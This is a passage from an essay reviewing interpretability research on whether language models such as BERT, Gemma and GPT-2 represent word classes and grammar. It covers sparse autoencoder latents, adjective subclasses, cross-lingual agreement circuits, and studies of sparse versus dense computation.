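The combinations without italics are the usual ones. People mostly use words for objects to refer, words for properties to modify, and words for actions to make statements. Languages differ in how many of the other combinations they mark, but every language that has a word like "is" uses it with objects or properties, even if it also uses it with actions. Haspelmath attributes this to efficiency, since listeners need a marker most when a word is used in an unexpected way. This explanation doesn't require universal categories in the mind. A model could learn the same frequencies from text in any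 language.

To compare languages, Haspelmath defines a noun as a root (a minimal form such as "dog") that denotes an object, a verb as one that denotes an action, and an adjective as one that denotes a property. Like the similar definitions taught in school, these leave out nouns such as "beauty" and verbs such as "know". Haspelmath accepts these omissions because the definitions are only for comparison. Grammar still determines the classes within one language.

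The Universal Dependencies tags are useful for comparing languages whichever side is right. But if Croft and Haspelmath are right, a probe trained on the tags measures agreement with one reasonable way of dividing a language into categories, and a model could represent Cantonese grammar accurately without a category for adjectives. Failing to find a single latent for nouns would then be weak evidence that a model lacks explicit grammar.

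### A group that the tags don't name

*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* found a broader grouping in Gemma 2 2B. It examined sparse autoencoder latents that are active on more than a tenth of all tokens, which is unusually often. To test whether word class explained this activity, the researchers used 10,000 sentences (about 200,000 tokens) from the Brown Corpus, a collection of American English tagged by part of speech. They merged similar tags, such as those for singular and plural nouns, and measured how well each word class predicted whether a latent was active.

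Their measure, the AUC, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. For a yes-or-no predictor, it is the average of the share of a latent's active tokens that belong to the class and the share of its inactive tokens that don't. If these shares are 85 and 75 percent, the AUC is 0.8.

Nouns and proper nouns together predicted some latents well, but verbs and other single classes did worse. The researchers then combined nouns, proper nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs into one group called "meaningful words", which predicted many of the frequently active latents in the early layers with an AUC of about 0.8.

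Linguists already have a similar distinction, between content words and function words, but none of the 17 tags corresponds to it. The match is also inexact, since in one pair of latents that point in nearly opposite directions, one was active on content words and the other on both proper nouns and words like "the" and "in".

The comparison between the merged group and single tags shows that Gemma distinguishes content words from other words, but it doesn't show that this broad distinction replaces narrower ones. If a latent is active on every content word and nothing else, and a fifth of those words are verbs, its AUC for verbs is (0.2 + 1) ÷ 2, or 0.6, because it also covers other content words. The study also excluded rarer latents by design, so it would have missed a latent active only on adjectives, which make up less than a tenth of English text.

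### Adjectives whose meaning depends on the noun

Models can also make finer distinctions than the tags do, as Elman's network did in separating animate from inanimate nouns. Goodale and Mascarenhas, in *Systematic polysemy in adjective-noun combination in contextual word embeddings*, looked for subclasses of adjectives. A French surgeon and a French carpenter are French in the same way, but a skilled surgeon and a skilled carpenter have different skills. Theories of meaning distinguish four classes of adjectives on this basis.

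| Class | Examples | What the noun does | Gain in sentence transformer | Gain in BERT-base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersective | French, bald | Leaves the adjective's meaning unchanged | 0.045 | 0.004 |
| Weakly subsective | tall, rich | Sets the standard, as in "a tall five-year-old" | 0.060 | 0.017 |
| Richly subsective | good, skilled | Supplies an activity to be good at | 0.093 | 0.024 |
| Intensional | fake, former | Names something the person may not be | 0.113 | 0.025 |

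Goodale and Mascarenhas placed each adjective before different professions in otherwise identical sentences, such as "Robert is a skilled surgeon" and "Robert is a skilled carpenter", and measured the cosine similarity between the adjective's hidden states. In all four models they tested, including two sizes of BERT, the hidden states of intersective adjectives varied least and those of intensional adjectives varied most, with the other two classes between them in the order shown. When only the person's name changed, the classes no longer differed.

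BERT therefore separates these classes, on average, by how much an adjective's representation changes with its noun. But the increase is gradual and doesn't show that BERT has four categories. Frequency may also contribute, because "good" and "bad" are far more common than "brunette" and "diabetic", and common words appear in a wider range of contexts in the training text.

The gains in the table come from a further experiment that tested whether the noun changes the adjective's representation in a predictable way. One linear probe predicted the adjective's final hidden state from its starting vector, and another also used the noun's starting vector. The gain is the increase in cosine similarity between the predicted and actual hidden states when the noun's vector is included. In the sentence transformer, a model trained to give paraphrases similar vectors, the gains follow the theory. They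 are very small in BERT. In RoBERTa-large, a related model, adding the noun made the predictions slightly worse for every class.

Goodale and Mascarenhas then replaced the professions with invented nouns, with vectors generated to resemble those of real nouns. The first result still held for BERT, but the noun's vector no longer helped the probe. It helped only in the sentence transformer, with gains of 0.016 for richly subsective adjectives and 0.022 for intensional ones. So there is little evidence that BERT combines adjectives with nouns by a general rule that a linear probe can detect.

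A related prediction failed for real nouns. Some theories imply that intensional adjectives such as "fake" stretch the meaning of "lawyer" to include people who aren't lawyers, whereas intersective adjectives such as "French" don't change it. A noun's hidden states should then vary more after intensional adjectives than after intersective ones. In BERT-large, the variation hardly differed between adjective classes, and in the sentence transformer, nouns varied most after intersective adjectives.

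### Grammar shared across languages

If a model used the same internal structure for grammar in different languages, that might seem to support Baker. The clearest example is subject-verb agreement. *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and continuous approaches to language* (Boleda, 2025) describes Ferrando and Costa-jussà's finding that a single circuit, or group of connected components, handles agreement in both English and Spanish in Gemma 2B. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reports that when Ferrando and Costa-jussà pushed the relevant activations for Spanish sentences in a direction taken from English ones, the predicted Spanish verb changed between singular and plural.

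That is stronger evidence than similar vectors would be, because a structure found in one language affects the output in another. But English and Spanish are related and have similar agreement rules, and agreement in number is a narrower property than being a noun.

Other studies suggest that models represent different languages with a mixture of shared and separate structure. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Understanding Language Abilities in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports shared directions for grammatical concepts even in models trained mainly on English. Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku found both components that work mainly for one language and abstract ones that several languages share, with more sharing in larger models. Language-specific components tend to lie in the early and late layers. In one experiment, changing fewer than 1 percent of a model's neurons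 substantially altered which language it was likely to write in. Sharing may develop gradually, since another study found that models first form separate representations for each language, which later converge.

However, structure that a model shares across languages may not be universal. One hypothesis in the survey is that some models convert other languages into an English-like internal form in the middle layers and convert the results back at the end. Such a model could group Cantonese words for properties with English adjectives because English dominated its training text, even if another grouping would suit Cantonese better. This would be the mistake Haspelmath warns linguists against.

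Cantonese and Mandarin would therefore be a better test than Spanish. Researchers could compare the hidden states for "young" with those for "cry" and "student" in sentences where Cantonese treats "young" like a verb. They could then check whether a model trained only on Chinese groups the words differently from a multilingual model.

So far, the evidence comes mostly from English. Graichen and colleagues reviewed 337 articles on grammar in transformers and found that 69 percent studied only English. They also estimated, from 1,557 results in 113 languages, that accuracy rises by about 7 percentage points with each step on a five-level scale of how much digital material a language has. Some of the languages most important to linguists' debate may therefore be the hardest to test. Lillooet, for example, has far too little text to train a large model on it alone.

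### Giving a model the categories

Researchers can also supply word classes to a network directly. Sennrich and Haddow did this for translation in *Linguistic Input Features Improve Neural Machine Translation* (2016). The classes could help with a word like "close", which German translates as *schließen* when it is a verb and *nah* when it is an adjective. Their system joined each word's vector end to end with a separate vector for its part-of-speech tag. For example, if "close" is (0.4, 1.2) and the verb tag is (1, 0), the network receives (0.4, 1.2, 1, 0). The class then has its own place in the input, although the network may still learn to ignore it.

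Sennrich and Haddow also supplied dictionary forms, inflections and grammatical relations. Depending on the languages, the extra inputs together raised translation quality by 0.6 to 1.5 points on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations. The gain was useful, but it shows that the network could already achieve most of that quality from words alone.

The extra information might be redundant for a model like BERT, which has already learned from a large amount of text. Sachan, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Do Syntax Trees Help Pre-trained Transformers Extract Information?* (2021) by giving BERT-style models parse trees, which show how the words in a sentence depend on each other. One version processed the tree after the transformer had finished, and another built it into the attention layers. The trees improved results on identifying who did what to whom and on extracting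 relations between entities. But the gains depended heavily on hand-annotated trees, which are rarely available outside research collections.

Part-of-speech tags pose practical problems for current language models. People can't annotate trillions of words, so a program would have to supply the tags. Even a program that is 97 percent accurate makes about one mistake in every 33 words, and it would do worse in languages with little annotated text. Developers would also have to choose a set of tags for every language, and linguists disagree about what those sets should be.

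Part-of-speech tags are also hard to add to models that predict the next word, because a word's tag can depend on what comes later. In "the old man the boats", "man" is a verb, but a reader can't know that until the second "the". A tagger that read the whole sentence would reveal information about the words the model was supposed to predict, and that information wouldn't be available when the model was writing new text. A tagger limited to the earlier words would avoid this, but it would have no evidence that the model lacked. Probes can already read word classes from hidden states, so there is little reason to expect such tags to help much.

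### Near-discrete grammar and graded meaning

Tags are symbols that a word either has or lacks, whereas vectors allow degrees. Boleda argues that language needs both, and that language models combine them. English has firm rules, such as "a student is" rather than "a student are", but speakers accept both "a group of students is" and "a group of students are". The border between word classes can also be unclear. "Frightened" is a verb form, but it behaves like an adjective in "the kid seemed very frightened", whereas nobody says "the email seemed very sent".

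Neural networks can produce both kinds of behaviour because they contain nonlinear steps. Boleda's example is the sigmoid function, which turns any number *x* into one between 0 and 1:

*σ*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*x*))

Inputs of −0.5 and 0.5 become 0.38 and 0.62, so small differences have a gradual effect. But inputs of −6 and 6 become 0.002 and 0.998, so the function works almost like a switch when its inputs are large. Training determines how a network uses this flexibility.

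Boleda calls behaviour "near-discrete" if a small part of the network plays a causal role in handling one piece of linguistic information in an interpretable way. In an older translation network, changing one neuron switched the French translation of "supported" from past to present. Other researchers have found attention heads that link a word like "its" to the noun it goes with. About 90 percent of the heads in GPT-2 small seem to respond to several unrelated things, but Boleda emphasizes the other 10 percent because the network could have been fully distributed.

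One of Boleda's main examples is a circuit in GPT-2 small that continues "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Some attention heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others suppress the repeated name, and a third group copies the remaining one. People can follow this algorithm step by step. However, it works by finding the name that isn't repeated, a shortcut also available in Zhang and McCoy's prompts, so the model doesn't need to represent an indirect object.

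The definition is also fairly permissive, since the small part need not be the only one that performs the task. For example, when researchers disabled the heads that copy the name, backup heads partly took over. Boleda acknowledges that the definition is fuzzy.

In a January talk, *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language*, Boleda (2026) raised stronger objections. Researchers usually choose a familiar grammatical category and then look for it, which could amount to cherry-picking. They may miss discrete mechanisms unrelated to grammar, and they don't learn how common such mechanisms are.

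Boleda and colleagues found that, in the last layer of several models, a few components of the vectors have extreme values on most inputs. There are 36 such components in Pythia 12B and 12 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. In many of the models, though not all, these components raise the probability of common words such as "the", "a" and "in", and the other components must offset this effect for the model to produce a rarer word. Boleda concluded that models sometimes use their capacity for discrete processing to handle word frequency rather than grammar.

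Word frequency and closed-class membership are hard to separate because the most common English words are mostly determiners, prepositions and conjunctions. A mechanism that favours frequent words will also favour closed classes. Comparing frequent nouns such as "time" with rare prepositions such as "amid" would help show which property matters.

The talk also drew on *Sparse or Dense?* (Kervadec, 2026), which tried to measure how much of a model each prediction needs. It found that preserving the performance of 13 models required a large proportion of their computation on average, with no sign of widespread sparse processing. Boleda had expected grammar to need less computation than meaning, but said the early results didn't look promising.

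A later version of the work reached a more favourable conclusion. Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, treated each model as a network of small operations, such as one attention head moving information from one token to another. A model with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer performs about 5 million of these on a text of 100 tokens. Starting from the output and working backwards, they kept the operations that contributed the largest vectors and set the rest to zero. They then compared the reduced model's predictions with the full model's:

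*δ* = ½ Σ |*P*(*v*) − *P̂*(*v*)|

The sum covers every token *v* in the vocabulary. If the full model gives "the", "a" and "his" probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the reduced model gives them 0.8, 0.2 and 0, then *δ* is ½ × (0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1), or 0.2. *δ* ranges from 0, when the predictions are identical, to 1, when no token has a nonzero probability in both models.

In 10 models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, about 0.1 percent of the operations were enough to recover the most likely next token. About 1 percent recovered the top tokens that make up 40 to 60 percent of the probability, but getting much closer to the full prediction took around ten times as many operations. The two papers may conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because a small core of operations can produce a rough prediction even if matching the model's full performance takes many more.

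That core is 0.1 percent of 5 million operations, which is still 5,000. It also varies little between texts, so it is unlikely to correspond to a particular word class or rule. Kervadec and colleagues found that models need less computation when the most likely next word is common, with correlations between −0.22 and −0.45. They link the sparse core to simple statistics such as word frequency.

Neither result rules out near-discrete grammar. A word class could depend on a few components within a computation that uses many others, and a small core could handle many unrelated things at once. Testing whether grammar is near-discrete would require interventions on particular grammatical categories, but only 19 percent of the studies Graichen and colleagues reviewed used interventions. The review lists near-symbolic mechanisms for grammar among the open questions.
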